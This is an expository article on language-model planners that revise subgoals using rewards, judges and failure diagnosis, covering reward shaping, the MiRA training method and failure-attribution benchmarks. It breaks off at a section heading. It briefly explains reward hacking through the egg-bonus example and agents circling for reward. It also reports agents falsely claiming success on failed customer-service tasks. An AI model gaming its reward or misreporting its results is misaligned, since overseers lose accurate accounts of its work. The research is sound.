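# Language-model planners that revise their subgoals using rewards and past attempts

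## What planners, subgoals, attempts and rewards are

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. A language-model planner is a large language model used to split a long task into smaller goals, which a robot or a program then tries to reach one after another. In *Large Language Models for Planning*, Cao, Men and colleagues (2025) list web navigation, driving simulators, the game Minecraft and travel planning among the uses of these planners.

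First plans often fail, for example because a cupboard turns out to be empty, a web page has a new layout, or the plan leaves out a step. Many systems let the model try again and add a record of its earlier attempts to its input. This record contains the actions, a score, and sometimes a written explanation of the mistake. The model then writes a new plan, which the system runs. The scores come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, with a number called the reward measuring how well it did.

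### Planner, executor and subgoal

Cao and colleagues define a planning problem by the states the world can be in, the available actions, a rule for which state follows each action, a starting state and a set of goal states. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the starting state to a goal state. Systems for long tasks usually work at two levels. The upper level splits the task into sub-tasks, and the lower level turns each sub-task into actions. The full plan is those action sequences joined end to end.

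The *planner* is the language model that writes and revises the list of subgoals. The *executor* turns one subgoal into actions. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (Aghzal, Stein and Yao, 2026) used a single model for both jobs on live websites. *HERAKLES* (Carta, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) paired a language model with a small neural network in the survival game Crafter. The language model picks a subgoal, and the network chooses individual moves until it reaches the subgoal or runs out of steps. Control then returns to the language model.

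A *subgoal* is an intermediate state or result that the plan requires the executor to reach on the way to the task's goal. Subgoal formats vary between papers. In *Few-shot Subgoal Planning with Language Models*, Logeswaran, Fu and colleagues (2022) wrote each subgoal as one of seven actions plus one of 80 kinds of object, such as "pick up apple". Aghzal and colleagues compared free text with PDDL, a formal planning notation for specifying what must be true before a step and what the step changes.

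There is no single correct way to divide a task into subgoals. On the same web tasks, human plans averaged about 3.0 subgoals, the model's PDDL plans 4.4 and its free-text plans 5.5. Not all the extra subgoals were useful, since 29 percent of those in the free-text plans matched nothing in the human plans.

### An example: heating an egg

Someone tells a household robot to heat an egg and put it on the table. The planner writes four subgoals: find an egg, take it, heat it in the microwave, and place it on the table. The executor starts with the first subgoal and searches the fridge, but the egg is on the countertop. It searches the fridge repeatedly, and nowhere else, until the attempt runs out of steps.

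This task comes from a simulation that Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues built in *ALFWorld* (2020). A program issues text commands such as "go to fridge 1" and gets back a line of text describing the result. Heating an object and putting it somewhere is one of six task types. The demonstration program in ALFWorld splits this type into six subgoals, because it counts finding the microwave and finding the destination as separate subgoals. An example prompt in *StateAct* (2024) has three, because it merges finding and taking.

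This failure is ordinary. In a transcript from *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), a model doing almost the same task in a kitchen with 36 surfaces, containers and appliances writes that eggs are commonly in the fridge and goes there first. The guess is sensible, and it causes trouble only when it is wrong and the plan includes no other place to look. *Asking Before Acting* (2023) reproduces a run in which the agent has to put a hot egg on a dining table but cannot find an egg. At its fourteenth action it writes that an egg may be hidden, and it is still writing this at its forty-second.

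### Attempts, checkers and rewards

An *attempt* is one try at the task, from when the environment resets until success, failure or the step limit. Researchers also call it a trial or episode. Shridhar and colleagues set the limit at 50 steps during training.

A planner can change its plan during an attempt as well as between attempts. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) separates methods that write the complete plan before any action from methods that extend or refine the plan as observations come in. A planner that refines its plan during the attempt could send the robot to the countertop right after the first look into the fridge, while one that plans only beforehand has to wait for the next attempt.

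A *checker* decides whether the executor has reached a subgoal or finished the task. It may be a program, a suite of software tests or a language model. A language model used as a checker is called a *judge*. Aghzal and colleagues define their checker as a function Φ(g, s′), which equals 1 exactly when the effects of subgoal g hold in the state s′ after the executor has acted. They use a judge to determine the value. In ALFWorld, a program can determine it because the simulator records where every object is.

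An *outcome reward* is a single score at the end of an attempt for success or failure at the whole task. The egg attempt earns 0. A *progress reward* is a score during the attempt for reaching subgoals or moving towards them. Suppose the robot finds, takes and heats the egg but never gets it to the table. The outcome reward is still 0, but a progress reward of one point per subgoal adds up to 3 out of 4. Carta and colleagues record both kinds at every step, with one number for the overall goal and one for the current subgoal.

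The *true objective* is what the designer wants, here a hot egg on the table. The *proxy reward* is the score that the loop actually uses. The two can differ even in a careful benchmark. Next to plain success, Shridhar and colleagues report a partial score that splits each task into conditions. For the egg these would be:

- the robot has heated some object;
- an egg is on the table;
- the robot has heated an egg and put it on the table.

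A robot that heats a mug and puts a cold egg on the table meets two of the three conditions. On heating tasks in unfamiliar rooms, in the visual version of the simulator, the agent finished 16 percent of the tasks and met 39 percent of the conditions. The partial score is a useful measurement, but if it were the reward, the robot that served a cold egg would receive two thirds of the maximum. *Reward hacking* means raising the proxy reward without a matching gain in the true objective, and researchers have produced it in experiments with language models.

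### The loop

With these terms the whole procedure fits in a few lines:

```
notes = empty
plan  = planner(task, notes)                  # plan
repeat:
    record = executor(plan)                   # execute: one attempt
    score  = checker(task, record)            # score
    if success or no attempts left: stop      # stop
    fault  = diagnose(plan, record, score)    # diagnose
    notes  = notes + useful parts of
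             (plan, record, score, fault)     # store
    plan   = planner(task, notes)             # revise
```

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) describes the loop in nearly this order. It stores a *reflection*, a text in which a model explains a failed attempt and gives advice for the next one.

The diagnosis line is hard to get right because it requires *credit assignment*, which means working out which subgoal or action was responsible for an outcome. The score of 0 for the egg attempt doesn't show which of the four subgoals went wrong.

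When the loop stops depends entirely on the checker. If the checker accepts a failed attempt, the loop ends with the task undone, and if it rejects a successful one, the planner revises a plan that worked.

Deleting the diagnosis and storage lines leaves a *memory-free retry*, in which the same model tries again without any information from earlier failures. Language models usually generate text with some randomness, so a second try can differ from the first and succeed by luck. The memory-free retry is therefore the basic control condition for any claim about revision.

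### Changing the prompt or changing the weights

The loop can change a planner's behaviour in two ways. Liu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models*, describe an agent by the formula

π_θ(z, a | h) = π_reason(z | h) · π_exec(a | h, z)

Here h is the history available to the model, z is the text it produces before acting (such as a plan), a is the action, and θ is the network's weights, the numbers that training sets. The formula multiplies the probability of the plan given the history by the probability of the action given the history and the plan, which gives the probability of the plan and action together.

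*In-context revision* keeps the weights θ fixed and changes h. The system adds earlier attempts, scores or reflections to the prompt, and the model writes a different plan because its input is different. This method doesn't require access to the weights and can work after a single failure, but the improvement lasts only as long as the added text stays in the prompt.

Training collects attempts and adjusts the model's weights, θ, to raise the expected total reward, J(θ) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The change stays in the model and affects later tasks, including those for which nobody has written notes. Any error in the reward also gets trained into the weights.

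Some systems mix the two. Logeswaran and colleagues keep the language model fixed but use the success or failure of its plans to train a second, smaller model, which re-ranks the candidate plans. Carta and colleagues train the planner and the executor together, so the planner has to learn which subgoals to pick while the executor's abilities are still changing.

### History

Plan revision is more than fifty years old. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) described PLANEX1, a program that carried out plans for a wheeled robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Another program, STRIPS, wrote the plans from a logical description of the rooms and the robot's actions. For each point in a plan, PLANEX1 computed the minimal set of facts needed for the rest of the plan to succeed. Before every action, it tested these sets, working backwards from the one for the finished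 task, and the first set that held determined the next action. This let the robot skip steps that were no longer needed and repeat steps that had failed. If no set held, PLANEX1 called STRIPS for a new plan that would lead back to some point in the old one. In Fikes's worked example, the robot has to push three boxes together, finds that a door listed as open in its model is closed, and makes a detour through two other doors.

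This preference for saving the old plan lasted for decades, as Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues describe in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*. *Plan stability*, by Fox, Gerevini and colleagues (2006), compared repairing the old plan with dropping it and starting afresh. According to *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025), it showed that repair could produce new plans faster and with fewer revisions. The same choice arises again with language models. Aghzal and colleagues prompt theirs to decide whether to continue from the last successful subgoal or write a new list of subgoals.

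Rewarding subgoals separately comes from hierarchical reinforcement learning, where one part of a learning system sets goals for another. In the early 1990s, Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* trained a stack of "managers" to find a goal in a 32-by-32-square maze. Each manager told the one below it to move to a neighbouring region or search the current one, and rewarded it for obeying, whether or not the order helped find the goal. The lower levels could therefore learn to follow orders while the orders were still wrong. The system learned more slowly than a standard learner at first, but much faster later.

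Recent designs keep this division. In *S3* (2026), a manager sets a new target at fixed intervals, and the worker's reward depends on how close it gets to that target. The manager receives the environment's reward plus an added term. Such a worker can score perfectly on a target that is useless for the task, so the choice of subgoals matters a great deal. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025) lists the benefits of a good division as better exploration, easier credit assignment and skills that carry over to other tasks. It also warns that a division poorly suited to the problem can slow learning or lead to worse behaviour than having none.

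Work on language-model planners accelerated in 2022. Logeswaran and colleagues gave a model 22 household instructions with their subgoal lists as examples, then asked it for lists for new instructions. GPT-J, an openly available model of the time, had the right list among its ten best guesses for 71 percent of instructions. Its top guess was right for 36 percent, and a better ranking rule raised that to 48 percent. The model needed no hand-written description of what each action does, because text about kitchens already contains much of that knowledge. STRIPS proved, within its model of the world, that a plan would reach the goal, but a language model's list comes with no such proof, so the main test is to run the plan. In 2023 Shinn and colleagues gave the model written advice drawn from failed attempts, and two other systems, DEPS and AdaPlanner, rewrote the plan itself after a failure.

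Anyone who wants to use such a planner needs to know what it receives from a failed attempt and which subgoals it changes in response. They also need to know whether revising works better than having the same model retry without memory of past attempts, and how the revision loop behaves when the reward is wrong, so that a higher score no longer means a better result.

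## Scoring an attempt: final success, subgoal progress or a judge's grade

Designers of a revision loop have four kinds of score to choose from.

| Score | Where it comes from | Cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome reward | A program compares the final state with the goal | Someone writes a test for every task; running it costs almost nothing | Where the attempt failed, and how close it came |
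| Programmed subgoal check | A program watches for particular events, such as picking up an egg | Someone writes a test for every kind of subgoal | Subgoals in unexpected wording; good routes that skip a subgoal |
| Judge's verdict | A language model reads the attempt | One model call per attempt, or one per step | Faults that leave no trace in the text or images it reads |
| Learned progress estimate | A network predicts how far along the attempt is | Usually many labelled attempts and a training run | Situations unlike those in its training data |

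An outcome reward is hard to game when a program checks the true state of the environment, but it carries little information. *Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customers' transactions, notes that comparing the final database with the correct one avoids a judge's errors but can't show where a run went wrong.

Subgoal checks come closer to locating the failure, provided that the planner and the checker use the same vocabulary. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba, 2026) describes a case where the vocabularies differed. A small open model, Qwen-2.5, wrote plans for an agent that had to fetch a key, unlock a door and walk to a goal in a grid world. The checker recognised subgoals by phrases such as "unlock the door", but the model wrote steps such as "Turn left to face east again". In three training runs of 30,000 steps each,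 the checker never marked a subgoal as complete, and the agent stayed on its first subgoal throughout every attempt. It succeeded less often than a learner without subgoals (9.3 against 28.1 percent), although both had far too little training for that gap to mean much.

### How often judges are wrong

A judge works with any wording and needs no task-specific program. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared 30 judges on 931 runs by agents that operate phone apps. One of its tests simulated choosing a judge for a new application by selecting the judge that did best on the other benchmarks and measuring its accuracy on one left out of the selection. Across five left-out benchmarks, the chosen judge was right about 86 to 92 percent of the time, and the best judge for each benchmark was at most 4.5 percentage points better.

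In some of the errors, judges rejected runs that had succeeded. They relied too heavily on the last screenshot and overlooked evidence from earlier steps, or missed a change that no screenshot showed, such as an internal setting. They also rejected runs that lacked visual confirmation of an irreversible action, and runs that met the benchmark's definition of success but not the judge's stricter one.

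The opposite error is accepting a failure, which agents make easier by announcing success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) used the state of the environment to identify failures, and found that agents had claimed success in 3 percent of them on simulated telecom support and in 45 to 48 percent on other customer-service tasks. Judges caught few of these false claims. For the same amount of human review, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge.

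A judge's accuracy depends heavily on what it is given to read. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, planted single faults in correct runs of a simulated support desk. For four types of fault that leave the final reply unchanged, a 14-billion-parameter judge given only the customer's request and the final reply flagged between 34 and 76 percent of the faulty runs. It flagged the matching fault-free runs at the same rate because its input was identical, so it was not detecting the faults. A judge's catch rate is therefore uninformative without its false-alarm rate on matching clean runs. When prompted to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. The support desk is artificial and fully predictable, so real tasks will be harder.

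### Do completed subgoals predict success?

A list of subgoals is useful for scoring only if attempts that complete more of them tend to succeed more often. The most detailed test of this is in *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, Google DeepMind, March 2026). The paper's training method, MiRA, rewards an agent for progress through subgoals. The paper uses WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 tasks on simulated websites, including a shop, a forum, a map and a code-hosting site. In nearly half of its attempts at these tasks, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck partway, often repeating the same few actions.

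Gemini 2.5 Pro also writes the subgoals. It receives the task, a screenshot of the starting page, and two worked examples for each kind of website, shuffled so that it doesn't copy a fixed pattern. It must write exactly four subgoals. For example, if the task is to report the total of a certain invoice, the subgoals are to open the invoices section, search for the invoice number, open the invoice, and find the total. During an attempt, the same model judges after each step which subgoals are complete.

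The researchers compared subgoal completion with final success on a validation set of attempts:

- Precision was 0.79. Of the attempts that completed all their subgoals, 79 percent succeeded.
- Recall was 0.60. Of the attempts that succeeded, 60 percent had completed all their subgoals.
- The AUROC was 0.84. This is the probability that a randomly chosen success completed a larger share of its subgoals than a randomly chosen failure, counting ties as half. Guessing would give 0.5.

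The recall figure means that four in ten successful attempts missed at least one subgoal. Sometimes the agent found a valid route that bypassed it. On the invoice task, for instance, an agent might spot the invoice in a list and never use the search box. A loop that required every subgoal would reject these successful attempts. The precision figure means that about a fifth of the attempts that completed every subgoal still failed the task.

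The share of completed subgoals therefore measures progress fairly well but is a poor test of success. The validation attempts came from an agent already trained with MiRA, so the numbers could differ for an agent that has never received rewards for these subgoals.

### Paying for progress: the egg bonus

The obvious way to use such a measure in training is to give a bonus for each completed subgoal. Suppose the egg robot has 50 steps and receives a reward of 1 for putting a hot egg on the table and 0.2 each time it picks up an egg. Picking the egg up and putting it down takes two steps, so the robot can do this 25 times for a total reward of 5. If it picks the egg up once, then heats and serves it, it receives only 1.2. A learner that maximises reward will therefore keep picking the egg up and putting it down, and never cook it.

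Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result in *When LLM Reward Design Fails*. They had a language model write reward functions for the same kind of key-and-door puzzle that Hounwanou and colleagues used. One function gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, so it got a high reward but solved the puzzle only about 5 percent of the time.

Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses are safe in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), the *potential*, which is higher for states closer to the goal. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives

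r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where r is the ordinary reward and γ discounts later rewards, as before. The agent gains when the potential rises and pays when it falls. This method is *potential-based shaping*.

For the egg, let Φ be 0.2 while the robot holds the egg and 0 otherwise, and set γ to 1 for simplicity. Picking up the egg then earns a reward of 0.2, and putting it down gives a reward of −0.2.

| Behaviour | Total with a bonus per pick-up | Total with shaping |
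|---|---|---|
| Picks the egg up and puts it down 25 times | 5.0 | 0 |
| Heats the egg and serves it | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The same cancellation works for any potential. Adding up the discounted bonuses over an attempt of T steps gives

Σ γᵗ [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every state along the way appears twice. The step that enters the state adds its discounted potential, and the step that leaves it subtracts exactly the same amount. Only the two ends remain. If the agent goes round a cycle of n steps and returns to s₀, the bonuses add up to (γⁿ − 1)Φ(s₀). That is zero when γ is 1 or when the potential at s₀ is zero, and otherwise a small loss, as long as potentials aren't negative. No cycle makes a profit.

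The starting term, −Φ(s₀), is the same for every policy (a rule for choosing actions). If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the final term approaches zero over an endless run. In an attempt with a step limit it doesn't, so the designer has to set the potential to zero when the attempt ends. Otherwise the robot earns 0.2 for still holding the egg when time runs out. Once the final term is zero, shaping shifts every policy's expected total by the same constant, so the best policy doesn't change.

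Ng and colleagues also proved that, without more knowledge of the environment, any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy optimal. Giving a bonus only once per attempt stops the robot from repeating an action to collect more reward, but it can still favor a worse policy. For example, a robot that gets 0.2 the first time it picks up each of ten kitchen objects can collect a total of 2, twice the reward for serving the egg.

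Bonuses without the guarantee can help or hurt. In the experiments of Wang, Tang and colleagues, hand-designed bonuses raised the success rate from 2.3 to 100 percent on one key-and-door puzzle but lowered it from 27 to 18 percent in a four-room maze. Bonuses with the guarantee don't necessarily speed up learning. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* tested such bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that they sped up training only slightly, but did much less damage than ordinary bonuses when badly scaled.

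### How MiRA learns its potential

Nobody can write down Φ by hand for thousands of web pages, so Wang, Gooding and colleagues trained a network to predict it. They needed a progress label for every step, while subgoals are complete at only a few moments, so they drew straight lines between those moments. If subgoal j was complete at step t_j and the next one at step t_{j+1}, the label at a step t in between is

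p*ₜ = (1 − w) · j/K + w · (j + 1)/K, with w = (t − t_j)/(t_{j+1} − t_j)

where K is the number of subgoals. Their example has three subgoals, which the agent completes at steps 2, 4 and 6 of a nine-step attempt. The label is 1/6 at step 1 and 1/2 at step 3. The last line runs to the end of the attempt, at step 9, instead of stopping at step 6, because agents often still have to scroll, check or submit something after the last subgoal. At step 7 the label is therefore 0.87.

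Only successful attempts received labels. The researchers also discarded attempts that took 15 steps or more or repeated one action more than five times, so that wandering wouldn't count as progress.

MiRA has two critics, which are networks that evaluate the agent's situation. The *value critic*, V, estimates the probability that the attempt will succeed, and it learns only from final success or failure. The *potential critic*, P, learns to predict the progress labels. The reward for each step is

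r′ = r + α[P(s′) − P(s)]

where r is the outcome reward and α sets the weight of progress. The researchers chose α = 0.3.

To update the agent, MiRA computes an *advantage* for each action, which measures how much better things went than V predicted:

A = λ[r′ + γV(s′) − V(s)] + (1 − λ)[G − V(s)]

The first bracket uses the reward from one step and V for the rest. The second uses G, the discounted sum of all the rewards that actually followed. The update makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while keeping the model close to a reference copy. Training runs in phases, and the failures in each phase guide the choice of tasks for the next.

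### What MiRA's rewards added

Gemma3-12B, an open Google model with 12 billion parameters, went from 6.4 to 43.0 percent success on WebArena-Lite. GPT-4-Turbo, a much older OpenAI model, scored 17.6 percent. Most of Gemma's rise was unrelated to subgoals, because ordinary fine-tuning on demonstrations had already brought it to 30.9 percent before any reinforcement learning. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, two earlier reinforcement-learning methods, DigiRL and WebRL, reached 33.3 and 35.1 percent.

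The fairest measure of the progress reward comes from removing it. The researchers took out one component at a time and averaged three runs for each version:

| Version | Success after the last phase |
|---|---|
| Full MiRA | 43.0% |
| No potential critic, outcome reward only | about 35% |
| One-step advantage only (λ = 1) | just over 37%, after falling to about 25% early on |
| A different update rule, which can only make sampled actions more likely | about 33% |

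Subgoal rewards thus added about 8 percentage points, or 13 of the 165 tasks. The one-step version did badly at first because the value critic was still inaccurate and nothing corrected its errors.

Success on held-out tasks also depended on the weight α. It rose from 30.9 percent with no progress reward to 36.4 percent at α = 0.3. The agent did worse at α = 0.5 (28.5 percent) and 0.8 (25.5 percent) than with no progress reward.

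The mix of failures also changed. The fine-tuned Gemma got stuck in about 33 percent of cases, and MiRA reduced this to 21 percent, but attempts that stopped with a wrong answer rose to about 31 percent. The researchers saw this rise in all their trained agents and attribute it partly to the judge that supplied the outcome reward, which often accepted an attempt for reaching the right page without checking the details of the answer.

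MiRA's progress estimate is also expensive, since a large model has to check subgoals at every step of every attempt. The usual alternatives are no easier for agents. Human labels for single steps cost a lot, and estimating a step's value by replaying the rest of the attempt many times is impossible once the agent has sent an email or deleted a file. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, found a way to do without labels. They compare a model after reinforcement learning with an earlier version of itself and score each action by

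β log [π(a|s) / π_ref(a|s)]

where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the newer and older versions give to action a in state s, and β is a constant. Actions that training made more likely get a high score. If training reached its optimum, this ratio equals the action's advantage exactly.

The method was tested on predicting which customer-service conversations would succeed. On airline tasks, it predicted success better than a judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, for three of the four models whose conversations were scored, with AUROCs between 0.72 and 0.87. On retail tasks, the judge did better for three of the four. The method requires probabilities from both versions of a model, so it works only where developers have released both.

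### Where the guarantee stops

MiRA's reward resembles potential-based shaping but doesn't meet the theorem's conditions, and Wang, Gooding and colleagues acknowledge that practical versions such as theirs relax the guarantee. The formula leaves out γ, although training discounts rewards with γ = 0.9. In the egg example, picking the egg up would add 0.2, and putting it down one step later would subtract only 0.18 after discounting, a net gain of 0.02 per round. With discounting, even endless repetition would add only about 0.11 in total.

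A bigger gap is that MiRA doesn't reset the potential to zero at the end of an attempt, so an attempt that stops on a page that looks nearly right keeps most of its progress reward. Before discounting, this reward is at most 0.3 with α = 0.3, but up to 0.8 with α = 0.8, which is close to the reward for success. That may be partly why high values of α did so badly. The researchers argue that the value critic protects the true objective because it learns only from outcomes, but the shaped rewards still enter the advantage that updates the agent.

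Hounwanou and colleagues aim for the full guarantee while using a language model to compute Φ. Given a description of the state and the current subgoal g, the model rates progress from 0 to 1, and the potential Φ(s, g) is this rating times a constant. Since the theorem holds for any bounded potential, they conclude that the ratings could be wrong in every state without changing which policies are optimal, and that bad ratings can only slow learning. They checked this on a problem with three states and four possible policies, where the same policy remained optimal even with potentials 10 to 20 times as large as the real rewards.

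The argument holds only while the subgoal stays the same. The bonus is γΦ(s′, g) − Φ(s, g), with the old subgoal g in both terms. When the robot takes the egg, the bonus for that step uses the rating for "take the egg", which is now 1. The next step subtracts the rating for the new subgoal, "heat the egg", which is still 0, so the two ratings don't cancel and the robot keeps a full bonus for finishing a subgoal. If it then puts the egg down and the planner lists "take the egg" again, the robot can earn the bonus a second time, which brings back the original problem. Using the new subgoal g′ in the first term, γΦ(s′, g′) − Φ(s, g), restores the cancellation.

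The three-state check didn't include a change of subgoal, so it could not have revealed this. There is no evidence yet on learning speed either, because the researchers switched shaping off in their one training experiment. Rating every step on their hardware would have taken weeks.

### Scores in the prompt of a frozen planner

These results all concern learners that maximise total reward. A planner with fixed weights instead reads the scores as text in its prompt, so two sets of scores that are equivalent for a learner may lead it to different plans. If the record shows +0.2 for picking up the egg and −0.2 for letting go of it at the table, the planner could treat serving the egg as a mistake. The guarantee doesn't cover such planners, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

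Wang, Gooding and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a checklist of its subgoals and had it judge at each step which ones it had completed, without any training. Success on WebArena-Lite rose from 23.0 to 32.1 percent, and the share of attempts that got stuck fell from 48 to 40 percent. The share that ended with a wrong answer rose slightly, from 9.5 to 12.0 percent.

Kadu and Krishnan (2026), in *ReflexGrad*, measured how often such a step-by-step judge is wrong. Their system works on ALFWorld's household tasks, also with fixed weights. After each step, a judge uses one model call to rate progress from 0 to 10. When five ratings in a row fall below 4, the system looks for the cause and writes a new plan.

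The judge overrated an irrelevant action in about 3 percent of roughly 8,000 calls. After an isolated error, the ratings recovered within two steps in 96 percent of cases. Several errors in a row did more harm, and the researchers traced 4 of the 33 failures in one full test run to them. These errors didn't inflate the reported success rates, because ALFWorld's own program decides whether a task is complete.

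From the 3 percent figure, Kadu and Krishnan calculate that at most 15 percent of triggers would be false (five ratings times 0.03). This doesn't follow, because a false trigger requires five ratings that are too low, and the errors they counted were ratings that are too high. A rating that is too high interrupts the run of low ratings, so a stuck robot carries on with its old plan. If each useless step has a 3 percent chance of such an error, the chance of at least one in five steps is about 14 percent. The calculation is therefore more informative about how often the system replans too late than about how often it replans needlessly.

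## Finding what failed and deciding whether to repair, replan or give up

The egg attempt ended with a score of 0. At least three different faults would produce that score, and each requires a different change.

| Fault | How it looks in the egg attempt | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong subgoal | The plan says "take an egg from the fridge", but the only egg is on the countertop | The subgoal |
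| Failed execution | The plan says "find an egg", and the executor searches only the fridge | The executor's search |
| Checker error | A hot egg is on the table, but the robot's arm hides it in the last image, so the judge reports a failure | The checker |

The robot here keeps returning to the fridge whether the subgoal is wrong or its execution fails, so its actions don't show which problem occurred. Only the wording of the subgoal shows whether the planner or the executor chose the fridge.

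In *Root-Cause Attribution Is a Search Problem*, Raj, Lee and colleagues (2026) assign each failure to the model, the environment, the grader or the harness (the software that connects the model to its tools). A broken microwave would be an environment fault, and rewording the subgoal "heat the egg" would not fix it. Aghzal and colleagues found that execution is the main bottleneck for web agents, so a loop that rewrites its subgoals after every failure will often change subgoals that did not cause the failure.

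### Naming the step that caused the failure

*Failure attribution* is the task of naming the step that caused an attempt to fail, usually the earliest one that contains a *decisive error*. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines a step as containing a decisive error if replacing its action with a correct one would have let the attempt succeed, assuming that everything before it stayed the same and everything after it went well. In the egg attempt, the decisive error is the second search of the same fridge, since going there first was a reasonable guess.

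Taken literally, this definition also covers mistakes that the agent later repaired, so human annotators have to leave those out. In 50 failed attempts, annotators found 381 mistakes, an average of 7.6 per attempt. Only one mistake per attempt was decisive, and the agent later repaired 62 percent of the others.

In *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*, Yeh, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use a looser definition, because several mistakes can together cause a failure and annotators usually can't rerun an attempt to test a replacement action. They count every step that was wrong given what the agent knew, was never corrected and contributed to the failure. This includes all the repeated fridge searches.

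The first standard test was Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed attempts by teams of language-model agents, 126 from automatically generated teams and 58 from hand-built ones. Each attempt is labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive step. According to Yeh and colleagues, even the best reasoning models then available identified the right step less than 15 percent of the time.

Several methods from 2026 try to do better. Yeh and colleagues train only on successful attempts, which are easy to collect. Their method, OAT, represents each step t as a vector hₜ taken from the internal activations of a language model. A small network learns how these vectors develop over a successful attempt. In a failed attempt, each step gets the score

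eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥₜ‖²

where ĥₜ is the vector that the network expects. Steps with high scores become suspects. After training on 100 successful attempts, OAT ran 200 to 5,000 times faster than methods that prompt a large model. It also beat them on F1, a measure that combines how many flagged steps are truly faulty with how many faulty steps get flagged.

But an unusual step isn't necessarily wrong, and a network that has seen only successes has no failures to compare it with. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents a method, SOAP, that learns from failed attempts in which nobody has marked the faulty step. Most steps in these attempts are still ordinary. SOAP finds the main directions in which the step vectors vary and selects a band of them. It gives a high error score to any step whose vector has only a small component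 along that band.

The most conspicuous step is often a consequence of the mistake. By its tenth search of the fridge, the robot looks more lost than it did at the second. SOAP corrects for this by passing suspicion backwards:

S̃ᵢ = Sᵢ + γBᵢ

Sᵢ is the step's own score, and Bᵢ is the average score of the later steps, weighted by how strongly the language model's attention links each one to step i. The constant γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much Bᵢ counts toward suspicion of step i. SOAP needs no step labels to build its reference directions, but the researchers used labelled attempts to choose γ, the band and other settings.

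Qi and colleagues' system, TrajDebug, instead follows each mistake through the attempt. It must quote both the mistaken statement and the evidence that contradicts it. It then checks whether the agent corrected the mistake and whether the mistake had a lasting effect, such as lost time. If the robot finally tries the countertop at step 45 of 50, it has corrected its error too late to cook anything. Finally, a language model chooses among the mistakes that mattered.

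The table gives the share of Who&When attempts in which each method identified the exact step that caused the failure. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues reported the results on half of the benchmark, and Qi and colleagues reported those on all of it, so small differences between the two sets of results mean little.

| Method | Tested on | Automatically generated teams | Hand-built teams |
|---|---|---|---|
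| GPT-4o, reading the whole log once | Half | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| OAT | Half | 16.7% | 10.1% |
| SOAP | Half | 47.6% | 34.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, reading the whole log once | All | 46.8% | 27.6% |
| TrajDebug | All | 48.4% | 22.4% |

Much of the progress since 2025 seems to come from better models, because Claude Opus 4.6 with a plain prompt did about as well as TrajDebug. SOAP got similar results from a model with only 9 billion parameters, though its lead on hand-built teams was measured on a test set of just 29 attempts.

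Failures in household tasks are harder to diagnose. On 100 failed ALFWorld attempts averaging 60 steps, TrajDebug identified the right step 26 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for the best directly prompted model. A loop that relied on TrajDebug would therefore act on the wrong step in about three out of four failures. Imperfect diagnoses can still contain useful advice. When Qi and colleagues turned them into guidance for a second attempt at the same task, success rose by 10.8 percent on average. The relevant comparison is the gain from retrying without any memory of the first attempt.

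### Searching again, and checking the links between subgoals

Another problem is that a judge given a long log tends to settle on the first plausible explanation and leave most of the log unread. In a method called Continual Search, Raj and colleagues had a judge make a diagnosis, then told it over three more turns to challenge its answer and look for evidence it had not examined. The control gave the judge the same number of turns but only asked it to reconsider.

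They tested this on 50 failures whose logs had a median length of 286,000 tokens, and scored whether the judge identified the type of root cause, not the exact step. Claude Opus 4.8's F1 rose from 0.47 to 0.61 with Continual Search, but only to 0.48 in the control. GPT-5.5's F1 rose from 0.36 to 0.57 in both conditions, so the extra turns alone explain its gain. On short logs, such as those in Who&When, the judge had already seen most of the evidence, and more turns often made it abandon a correct answer.

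A planner that revises its subgoals may need to know only which subgoal failed, not the exact step, and this is easier to check when the task has a formal structure. *MobileWeave* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds phone tasks as small programs. One part might read a value in one app, and the next might enter it in another. The test for the whole task comes from the same program, so it checks the links between parts as well as each part's result.

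He and colleagues gave each failed run one of five labels:

- the agent left out a subgoal;
- it acted on the wrong object;
- it carried the wrong value from one subgoal to the next;
- it stopped too early;
- it failed in the transition between subgoals.

A checker that tests each subgoal separately could miss that a robot acted on the wrong object, for example by heating a mug and then serving a cold egg.

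Such failures can occur even when every part is easy for the agent. He and colleagues trained a model on single-function tasks and picked out 253 combined tasks whose parts it completed reliably. On 42 of these, it succeeded only 9 percent of the time. Rewriting any one subgoal would be a poor response, since the model could already do each part by itself. The method requires access to the apps' code, which a planner working on ordinary websites won't have.

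### The price of changing a plan

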